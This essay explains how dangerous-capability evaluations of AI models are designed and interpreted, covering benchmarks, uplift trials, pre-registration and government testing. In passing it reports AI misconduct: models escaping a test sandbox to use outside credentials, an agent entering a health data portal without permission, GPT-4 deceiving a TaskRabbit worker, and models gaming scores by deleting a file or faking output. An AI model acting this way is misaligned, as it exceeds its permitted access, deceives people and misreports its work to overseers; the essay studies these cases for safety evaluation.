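# Designing pre-deployment evaluations for dangerous capabilities of AI systems

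## What a pre-deployment evaluation is and who runs it

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that the developer, a government or a prospective buyer runs on an AI system before it goes into general use. Some of these tests check whether the system does its job, such as whether a police camera picks out the right faces. A dangerous capability evaluation checks whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most dangerous capability evaluations test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models now also work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

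Developers and governments worry mainly that a model might do one of three things: help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, find software flaws and use them to break into computer systems, or do AI research on its own, so that AI systems improve faster than people can check them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists these among nine dangerous capabilities. The other six are deception, persuasion, political strategy, long-term planning, awareness of its own situation, and the ability to copy itself and keep running outside its developer's control. The paper is concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

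A model can have an ability and seldom use it harmfully, so Shevlane and colleagues proposed separate tests for capability and propensity. Anthropic ran a propensity test on its model Claude Mythos 5.2 before releasing it in November 2026. It gave the model more than 1,800 problems in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rates Mythos 5.2 as its most capable model for cybersecurity, so the drop does not indicate a loss of skill.

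### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Testing a model before release gives the developer a chance to withhold it, delay it or add safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests). Testers can also work with versions that ordinary users never see, such as a model without its safeguards. Because there are no real users to observe yet, testers have to guess who might misuse the model and how, and then build a task that stands in for the misuse. Monitoring after release lets the developer see what people actually do with the model, including things no tester thought of, but by then those people already have access to it. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) cannot take them back.

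Shevlane and colleagues wanted testing to continue after release because developers keep changing their models, by training them further or connecting them to new tools, and because users find abilities that the testers missed. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had been out for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it considerably better at some tasks. The model had not changed, so any pre-release test without that kind of prompt would have understated its ability at those tasks.

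A model can be dangerous even before release. A developer's own staff may use it for months beforehand, and Shevlane and colleagues suggested that this internal use might need its own evaluation. Testing can also do damage. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal without permission, Reuters reported in *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* (CNA). By one account, this happened during testing.

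### Four forms of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions scored the same way for every system, so testers can easily repeat it and compare models. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, for example, consists of 1,829 software flaws that people had already found and published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. These scores are an imperfect guide to how much harm a model could do, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack and some of these public flaws may have been in the model's training data.

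Difficulty labels can mislead too. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored on FrontierCyber, Irregular's own benchmark. The model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. Either the higher score on Hard than on Medium is noise, or the people who graded the challenges misjudged which ones are harder for a model.

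In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways to make the system do harm or to bypass its protections. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends red-teaming for finding new risks and deciding which of them to measure systematically. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful search is harder to interpret because the result depends on how skilled the testers were and how long they had.

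An uplift trial is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, two groups attempt steps of a protocol for making a pathogen, one with a language model and the other with web search only. The difference between the groups' results estimates the risk that the model adds to what the internet already offers. Benchmarks and red-teaming don't measure this added risk.

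Readers can easily mistake opinions about uplift for measurements of it. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had people work on a problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage from Anthropic's report in which 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. They may have been right, but they were estimating how they would have performed without it. An uplift trial would have observed that performance in a control group.

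A field trial tests a system in the setting where people intend to use it. The Frontier Model Forum leaves field trials out of its taxonomy, and for dangerous capabilities the reason is clear, since evaluators can't give a model to terrorists to measure the harm they do with it. The nearest substitute is a limited release to defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers. Anthropic did this with the first Mythos model in April 2026, giving it to selected partners so they could strengthen their systems before others had the technology. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has worked with successive Claude models in this way. One of its engineers said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities. This evidence comes from real software, but the users were friendly and had access to expert help.

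Testers must choose which version of the system to test. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a maximal capability evaluation, which measures the most a model can do before its developer adds safeguards, from a safeguard evaluation, which measures what users can still get it to do afterwards. Testers cannot infer from a reassuring result on the safeguarded model what someone could do with stolen weights.

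### False reassurance and needless restriction

An evaluation gives a false positive when it indicates a dangerous capability that the system does not have, or has too little of to matter. It gives a false negative when it indicates no dangerous capability but the system has one.

A false negative leads the developer to release the model with too little protection, and it falsely reassures governments and customers too. Shevlane and colleagues called this kind of reliance on evaluations "overtrust". A false positive leads to needless restrictions. Anthropic's June 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 but has stricter safeguards, shows what restrictions can involve. Anthropic said at the launch that without safeguards people could misuse the model's cybersecurity abilities "to cause serious damage", so it passed risky queries on cybersecurity, biology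 and chemistry to a weaker model. An Anthropic manager conceded in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that some legitimate scientific and security work would get the weaker model too.

By November Anthropic had cut such blocks by about 55% from one version of Fable to the next, while describing the safeguards as equally robust. If that is right, much of the earlier blocking protected nobody. In that case the model did have the dangerous capability, and the filters were at fault. But an evaluation that wrongly found a dangerous capability would put the same burden on biologists and security researchers with no danger to justify it.

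The two errors affect different people at different times. Customers notice needless restrictions at once and complain, and the developer can lift them within weeks. False reassurance may be discovered only after an attack, which would mostly harm people who never used the model. For harms on the scale that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind, this is a good reason to accept more false positives, though a company with a product to sell has reasons to prefer fewer.

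Success on a test is much stronger evidence than failure. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. Those successes show that the model can do this task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, which shows only that it did not succeed with the tools, time and instructions it had. The institute treats its results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. Models may also suspect that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges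 that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Facial recognition is a useful comparison because police have tried it on real streets since 2016, leaving a record of field trials to compare with laboratory tests. Research on language models mostly lacks such a record. The comparison is limited, since a system that confuses two faces is doing its job badly, and Shevlane and colleagues expressly exclude that kind of failure. In a false positive, the system matches a passer-by to a wanted person, and an officer may stop someone who has done nothing. In a false negative, the system misses a wanted person who walks past. How often a trial finds either error depends on whom the testers count, where they put the cameras and whether they know who was really in the crowd. The same choices shape trials of language models, but their effects are easier to see with faces.

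### From a research proposal to company policy

Tests for dangerous capabilities were already under way when Shevlane and colleagues wrote in May 2023. A team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had examined GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release for the ability to spread and sustain themselves. In the course of this it used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. OpenAI and its outside testers had also tried GPT-4 on hacking and on buying certain chemicals. (The Alignment Research Center's team later became METR, now one of the best-known independent evaluators.)

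The 2023 paper added a plan for connecting such tests to decisions. Developers would test smaller models before training a large one, test again during training and before release, and delay or stop if the results were bad enough. The paper assigned this work to the developer's own staff, who know the model best and have the deepest access to it, to outside researchers, and to independent auditors, of whom there were then very few. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the paper with people from universities and nonprofits, and the three companies soon wrote versions of the plan into policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each policy sets capability thresholds at which the company promises stronger protection.

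People disagree about how firmly the tests bind the companies. Mowshowitz, who reviews Anthropic's safety reports with each release, thinks most of the company's decisions have been good, but that it gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. He asked what higher number would have triggered the next biological threshold.

### Which governments test, and in what order

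In the United States, this work is done by a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, it has since renegotiated those agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of laboratories to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

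A separate scheme deals with hacking. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models. The administration completed the framework at the start of August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as assessments of a model's offensive cyber abilities. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell what the tests involve or what would count as a bad result.

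The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make review compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill allows 30 days for the evaluation, with a possible 30-day extension, and lets developers release if the government misses its deadline.

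The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023. It tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological misuse, whether they can act autonomously, and how strong their safeguards are. It too depends on developers' consent. In its first two years or so it studied more than 30 advanced systems, by its own count in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

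In September 2026 the US and British governments' claims to early model access conflicted. Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had not given the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release, which caused concern in the British government. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an unnamed US official defended it as existing policy for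 every new frontier model. The June order is consistent with this request, since it offers the US government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners.

The United States is asking to test models first, but its testing centre has less money than Britain's. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación from November. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research, and was reporting informally to a White House office.

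British officials played down the dispute, and the institute kept at least some access. Its director told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. In November, the institute and two other outside groups, METR and a firm called Frontier Design, tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them.

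## Turning a feared harm into a task that can be scored

Testers can't ask anyone to make a biological weapon, so they set a safer task and infer the danger from the result. That inference has several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the result misleading.

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs (now Irregular) set out the steps, using examples from cybersecurity. Testers begin with the decision they want to inform, such as whether to release a model. They then write a threat model, which states who might cause the harm, by what steps and with what resources. From this they work out which ability would help that person most, and how much of it would be dangerous. They design a task and a way to score it only after that.

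In a worked example from Gekker and colleagues, an official worries that software developers at power plants and similar sites could use an AI system to attack their own employers. These developers can already program and know the site, so testing whether the system can teach programming or research the target from outside would be pointless. They lack the skill to spread an attack from one computer to the rest of the network. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest that the threshold is met if the system writes code that spreads through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts. Testers can run that code against the security products that such sites use. If the official were worried about outsiders, the system's ability to research the target would matter again, and this test would not measure it.

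### From "a novice needs laboratory skill" to a score

In biology, a common version of the argument starts with a person who has little laboratory training and wants to make a known virus. Suppose experts think the hardest step for this person is getting experiments to work, because experiments fail for reasons that published instructions don't mention but an experienced colleague would recognise. A model that could diagnose failed experiments would remove much of that difficulty. A safe proxy for this ability is a set of questions about failures in ordinary virology research. The model's score is the share it answers correctly, compared with the share expert virologists answer correctly.

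The experts may be wrong about which step is hardest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls a test of one supposed obstacle a bottleneck assessment. It gives the example of a model that fails at thinking up new biological threats, the supposed obstacle, but helps an attacker in a way nobody tested. Two models together might also get past an obstacle that neither could alone. The alternative is a threat simulation, in which people or models carry out a long stretch of the process. This relies less on guesses about which step is hardest but takes far more time and money.

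Sometimes attackers lack equipment rather than knowledge. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) cite virologists who point out that well-equipped laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without anyone noticing. If that is what stops most attackers, a model that gives excellent advice adds little to the risk. Ho and Berg also give the counterargument that quite a lot of people already have access to such laboratories.

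Even with the right ability in view, the proxy task may measure something else. Gekker and colleagues collected several cases from AI testing:

- A model passed a hacking exercise by writing out both a command and the contents of the file it was supposed to open. It had never opened the file. The exercise was in its training data.
- A system doing a debugging task earned points for producing text identical to a certain file. It deleted the file, submitted nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.
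- Several evaluations took their tasks from a student hacking competition in which some puzzles, such as finding a way through a maze, have little to do with hacking.

All of these can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Testers can also understate the danger, for example by cutting off internet access for safety when a real attacker would have it.

Pass/fail scoring gives a zero to a model that gets 90% of the way through an attack and fails at the last step. That is reasonable if the fear is a model acting alone, but partial credit would be more informative if the fear is a model helping a person, because the person might manage the last step.

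### What the Virology Capabilities Test covers

The best-known benchmark for laboratory troubleshooting is the Virology Capabilities Test, built by SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics. Each of its 322 questions, described in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, presents a laboratory situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next; 221 include an image. Virologists wrote the questions from their own experience, other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

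The questions were hard for virologists as well. Experts averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test.

Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative about biological risk than two other common benchmarks. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy consists of multiple-choice questions that often resemble a science quiz. LAB-Bench includes published protocols into which its makers inserted errors for the model to find, but a real attacker could just look up the correct protocol. OpenAI has since tested a biology model on more natural mistakes. The model's safety report, *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), lists a benchmark of real errors in expert-written protocols that depend on practical know-how.

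SecureBio excluded general molecular and cell biology from the Virology Capabilities Test, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining techniques are standard in everyday research, so a high score doesn't measure how hazardous the model's knowledge is. The test also involves no physical work. A model may correctly identify a contaminated cell culture, but someone still has to grow the next one without contaminating it. Ho and Berg think sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of this hands-on skill, but they agree that question-and-answer tests generally don't measure it.

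The questions are also already written, whereas a beginner would have to notice that something had gone wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful answer. SecureBio accepts this objection "to some degree" but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can get a beginner far enough to need expert help.

The comparison with experts also needs care. A correct answer is one that a few virologists agreed on, and individual virologists often failed to give it. SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have absorbed the views of many experts. It also found a few cases in which models' answers consistently differed from the answer key, and it isn't obvious which were right. The 52.0% score is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 gives the advice a group of virologists would, but much weaker evidence that a beginner with GPT-5.5 could do a virologist's job.

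### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers want it to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers test for things, such as personality, that they can't observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper about language model benchmarks, breaks the idea into parts. Face validity means the test looks reasonable at first sight, and content validity means its tasks include all the important aspects of the ability. Criterion validity means its scores agree with other evidence about the same ability.

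*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two main ways that tests fall short: they leave out part of the ability, or something irrelevant affects the score. A written driving exam has both problems, because it leaves out steering and favours people who read quickly. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out manual skill, and a model may gain some points on any multiple-choice test by spotting patterns in how people write wrong answers.

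Criterion validity is the biggest gap for biology benchmarks. To establish it, researchers would need to show that models with higher scores help people more in a real laboratory. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* proposes that researchers running an uplift trial record where the model helped participants and where it misled them, then check whether the model shows the same strengths and weaknesses on benchmark questions about the same methods. If it does, researchers could use the benchmark to estimate the uplift from later models without running a new trial. SecureBio estimates that a large uplift trial costs millions of dollars, while developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands. For now, it describes the link between benchmark scores and potential harm as poorly understood.

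People who disagree about the size of the risk often agree on this point. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from the concern that AI could assist terrorists, and finds that scores are rising markedly but that it is unclear what they mean for society's actual risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which is more critical of existing assessments, recommends more precise threat models and realistic experiments with clear controls.

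Benchmarks are more useful for ruling out a danger than for confirming one. Ho and Berg regard a low score as a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, and a high score as ambiguous. A high score is still the stronger evidence about whether the model can do the task, but Ho and Berg are using the score to judge the risk of harm. If testers have tried hard to draw out a model's ability and it still can't answer questions about failed experiments, it probably can't guide someone through real ones. If it can answer them, the person it is helping may still fail at another part of the process.

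### Five properties of a good proxy task

Uplift trials can include the physical work that benchmarks omit, but researchers still have to choose a task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that a good task should be safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance.

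The task must stay safe even when it goes wrong. Beginners make mistakes, so it isn't enough for the instructions to avoid dangerous substances. If two harmless materials in the room become hazardous when mixed, the task fails this requirement even if mixing them isn't part of the instructions.

A resolving task is one that hardly anyone in the control group can complete. The arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose an AI system is a great help and halves the share of people who fail:

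| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Largest difference possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 55% | 45 points | 90 points |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points | 50 points |
| 80% | 90% | 10 points | 20 points |
| 95% | 97.5% | 2.5 points | 5 points |

The system is equally helpful in every row by this measure, but with 40 people in each group it would produce 18 extra successes on the hardest task and one on the easiest. Chance alone could easily produce or hide a difference of one. The Los Alamos task had this problem because four of the five people without AI succeeded on the first day, so the AI group could do better by one person at most. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the task easier.

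A ceiling on scores can also make a success criterion meaningless. In a trial of planning for bioweapons acquisition, Anthropic set a threshold for Claude Opus 4 of five times the score people reached with only the internet. Ho and Berg noticed that the internet-only score was 25%, which put the threshold at 125%. That may make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores.

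High success in the control group can also be a real finding. Planned Obsolescence's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* considers a demanding test in which most people succeed with or without AI. It argues that this would be bad news, but that adding safeguards to AI models probably wouldn't reduce the danger much. That conclusion only follows if the task is about as hard as the real thing, and we would learn very little from the same result on an easy proxy.

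A representative task resembles what the person in the threat model would have to do, with the equipment that person would have. The equipment matters because it may affect which errors the model makes. While designing the trial, the Los Alamos researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech, and it frequently told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The threat model also determines what to measure. If the threat is a lone attacker who wants to cause a disturbance, recording whether participants finish in time may be enough. If the attacker needs a certain amount of a toxin to target particular people, researchers would measure how much of a harmless substitute participants produce.

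In a segmented task, people can attempt each part even if they failed the one before. Otherwise, when a task is very hard, almost everyone in both groups fails early, and the evaluation can't show whether the AI would have helped with later parts. Segmenting also shows which parts the AI helps with.

The results of an objective task depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion. The Los Alamos researchers would rather measure the density of a bacterial culture with an instrument than have someone note that the yield was "high".

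These requirements are in tension. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect that finding a task that is both resolving and representative would take an immense investment in trial runs. They recommend starting with a representative task and making it harder, for example by allowing less time, leaving out ingredients or mislabelling samples. A time limit seems reasonable if an attacker would also be in a hurry. Mislabelled samples are harder to justify, because the trial would then partly measure how well people detect sabotage, which most threat models don't involve.

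### Correct answers and real effects

*From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’* (Yeung and Li, 2025) uses police trials of facial recognition to distinguish functional performance from operational effectiveness. Functional performance is how well a technology does its specific task, such as matching a face in a crowd to the right photograph. Operational effectiveness is whether using the technology achieves its purpose, such as arresting wanted people. Software can match faces very well and still be of little use if officers can't find the person in the crowd, confirm who it is and lawfully make an arrest.

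The facial recognition trials in Berlin and Nice relied mainly on volunteers, which suits a test of functional performance. Police in London and South Wales looked for people they actually wanted, so their trials could provide some evidence about operational effectiveness. Yeung and Li argue that testers should say in advance which of the two they are measuring, because each needs a different design.

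The Virology Capabilities Test measures a language model's functional performance, which is whether it gives the right answer. Operational effectiveness depends on whether a person gets further with the model than without it. The purpose here is an attacker's, so testers hope the model will be ineffective. Correct answers don't guarantee effectiveness. In the Los Alamos pilot, the version of ChatGPT used in the final trial seemed to have stopped inventing red buttons, but participants reported that its long, detailed answers slowed them down.

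An uplift trial in a laboratory comes much closer to measuring operational effectiveness, though only for part of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to arrange. The gap between test and real attack is probably smaller for a model that breaks into computer networks by itself, since nobody has to understand its advice and carry it out. However, a real network may have staff who notice the intrusion and respond.

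### Whether to model novices or experts

Testers disagree about whose abilities to measure. The main argument for measuring novices is that there are far more of them than experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, a country of 100 million people would contain about 100 such people, but a group of 100,000 trained biologists would contain, on average, a tenth of one. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* similarly argues that the risk depends on how many people have access to the necessary skills, and that widely available models greatly increase that number. Some experts could also do serious harm without AI already, so a model may add less to the danger they pose.

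One reason to include experts in trials is SecureBio's guess that the first people to use AI in a biological attack will be those who could almost have done it anyway and needed a little extra help. Past cases give this guess some support. The FBI concluded that an army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific training working on its biological weapons. Experts also know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit from a model well before beginners do. A developer that waits for beginners to succeed in a trial could therefore learn of the danger too late.

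Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 covers models that can replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, observes that Anthropic's testing now focuses on whether models can replace experts or substantially speed up their work.

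But a model below the CB-2 threshold can still be dangerous when skilled people use it. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below that threshold but said that, without its safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Safeguards may also protect less against experienced people than against novices. When SecureBio's experts questioned the pre-release GPT-5.5, it tended to give general guidance and withhold practical details. They thought this probably made it less useful to novices, but that an experienced person might still use it to plan research and identify the main obstacles.

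AI Frontiers objects that companies are starting to set thresholds so high that virologists, who have enough skill to do great harm, would score too low to cause concern. This is a fair criticism of any threshold that requires a model to beat experts before it raises concern. Expert performance can still be used for reassurance, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, because novices who perform far below experts on the key technical tasks even with a model's help probably haven't overcome the obstacle.

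Testing one group doesn't show how much a model would help the other. A model that fails to teach virology to people with no biology training might still supply the one thing that a biology graduate lacks. If SecureBio is right about who will act first, people with partial training deserve more attention than novices or experts. They are also harder to test, because many could complete a beginner's task without AI. A trial would need a more difficult task, or a measure such as the time taken, to show whether the model had helped.

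## Writing down in advance what result will count

After choosing a task and a way to score it, testers must decide which scores would change the deployment decision. If they wait until they have the results, they may choose the interpretation that suits them, even without meaning to cheat. For example, a developer with a launch date can easily persuade itself that a score of 62% is acceptable. Pre-registration guards against this by having testers make a dated record of their question, criteria and planned analysis before they know the results.

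### From clinical trials to AI tests

The practice began with clinical trials. A drug company that measures a dozen outcomes and publishes only the good ones can make a useless drug look effective, or a harmful one look safe. In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse to publish new trials unless the researchers had entered them in a public registry before enrolling patients. Many social scientists took up the practice in the following decade, after researchers failed to reproduce well-known findings.

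*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, recommends that AI testers borrow tools from older fields for uplift trials, such as the American Economic Association's trial registry, the AsPredicted templates that psychologists use, and SPIRIT, a guideline on what the written plan of a clinical trial should contain.

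Registering a plan adds almost no delay, because the registry only has to store the plan and the date. Getting permission requires a review, such as those that ethics boards in the United States conduct for research on people and the Food and Drug Administration conducts for drug trials. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which proposes a similar screening of AI research plans, describes these existing reviews as much slower than an automated system could be.

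### What goes into the record

The entries below are for an invented uplift trial, in which science graduates with no laboratory training try to work out why experiments failed.

| Item | Example entry | What testers could do later without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Does the model help these graduates diagnose failed experiments? | Switch to a question that the data happen to answer |
| Main outcome | Share of 20 faults each person diagnoses correctly | Promote whichever measure gave the result they wanted |
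| Criterion | Concern if the AI group is at least 15 points ahead | Decide that 16 points is a small difference |
| Sample size | 60 people in each group | Add people until the result changes |
| Stopping rule | Analyse once, after the last person finishes | Stop on a lucky day |
| Exclusions | Leave out anyone who attempts fewer than 5 faults | Drop the people who spoil the pattern |
| Analysis | Compare the two group averages | Try several methods and keep one |

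The stopping rule affects how likely a trial is to find a difference that isn't there. Suppose the model makes no difference, and the researchers use a test that has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. If they run that test at five evenly spaced points during the trial and stop as soon as it finds a difference, their chance of a false finding rises to about 14%.

Benchmark tests also need a record made in advance, even though no people take part, because testers can vary the prompts, the number of attempts and the answer format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, which requires the model to identify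 every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A tester who chose the format after seeing these results could have reported either no progress or clear progress. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, but a record made in advance would show whether the format was chosen before the results were known.

A plan in the testers' own files is weak evidence that the criterion was set in advance, because nobody else can check the plan's date. A public registry is better, and the researchers who ran one large laboratory trial of AI help in biology used one to record their plan and later amendments. Some plans contain details that could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues also accept a confidential copy held by a credible third party, such as a government testing institute. Either arrangement requires the testers to have a criterion,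 and police forces have run street trials of facial recognition without stating one.

### What choosing an outcome late can do

Even if a model gives people no help, one group in an uplift trial will do a little better than the other by chance, so researchers need a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to attribute to chance. The significance level is the probability they accept of finding an effect when there is none, usually 5% by convention.

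That 5% applies to one outcome. If the researchers measure five independent outcomes, the chance that all five correctly show no effect is 0.95^5, or 77%, so the chance of at least one false finding is 23%. With 20 outcomes, it is 64%. If the researchers publish only the outcome that showed an effect, readers will think the risk of a false finding was 5%. Outcomes within a trial are seldom fully independent, since a person who does well on one step tends to do well on the next. The true risk with five outcomes is therefore lower than 23%, but usually still well above 5%.

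The simplest remedy is to name one main outcome in advance and treat the others as supporting evidence. Researchers who need all five can test each at the 1% level, which brings the combined risk of a false positive back to just under 5%. With this stricter threshold, they will miss more real effects.

Missing real effects is the bigger worry in a dangerous capability evaluation, because the developer usually hopes to find nothing. Suppose a model helps with all five outcomes, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting each effect. The chance that at least one of the five shows no significant effect is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A developer that picked its main outcome after seeing the data could therefore report no significant help in about two trials out of three, even though the model helped with everything. A stricter significance level would make this worse. Naming the main outcome in advance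 protects against both false positives and missed effects.

### Rule-in and rule-out results

A rule-out result is one that testers accept in advance as strong evidence that a capability is absent. A rule-in result is strong evidence that it is present. Most tests are good at providing only one of these, and which one depends on how hard the test is.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The testers register in advance that a score below 60% will be strong evidence against expert-level ability, because novices with an undergraduate science education score 60%. Choosing from a list of answers is probably much easier than rescuing a real experiment, so a model that can't match novices on the easier test almost certainly lacks the harder skill. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and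 the testers must then investigate further. They also acknowledge that the test may be flawed, because about 30% of the questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most misuse wouldn't involve.

A low score can be stronger evidence than a high one. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the testers begin by thinking the model is equally likely to have the expert skill or lack it. A model with the skill would score below 60% only 2% of the time, while a model without it would do so half the time. A score below 60% would then lower the probability that the model has the skill from 50% to about 4%, while a higher score would raise it only to about 66%.

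Passing a very hard test, such as the British institute's Zero Energy network, is convincing evidence that a model has the capability, but failing it proves little.

Testers can also rule out a capability by comparing models. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests, and that Opus 5.5 does not reach its higher risk thresholds. This is reassuring about Sonnet if Anthropic judged Opus correctly and "most tests" includes the ones that matter for weapons. McCaslin and colleagues warn that relying on such comparisons can create a ratchet effect, in which each new model looks unremarkable beside the last one while the overall level of capability becomes dangerous.

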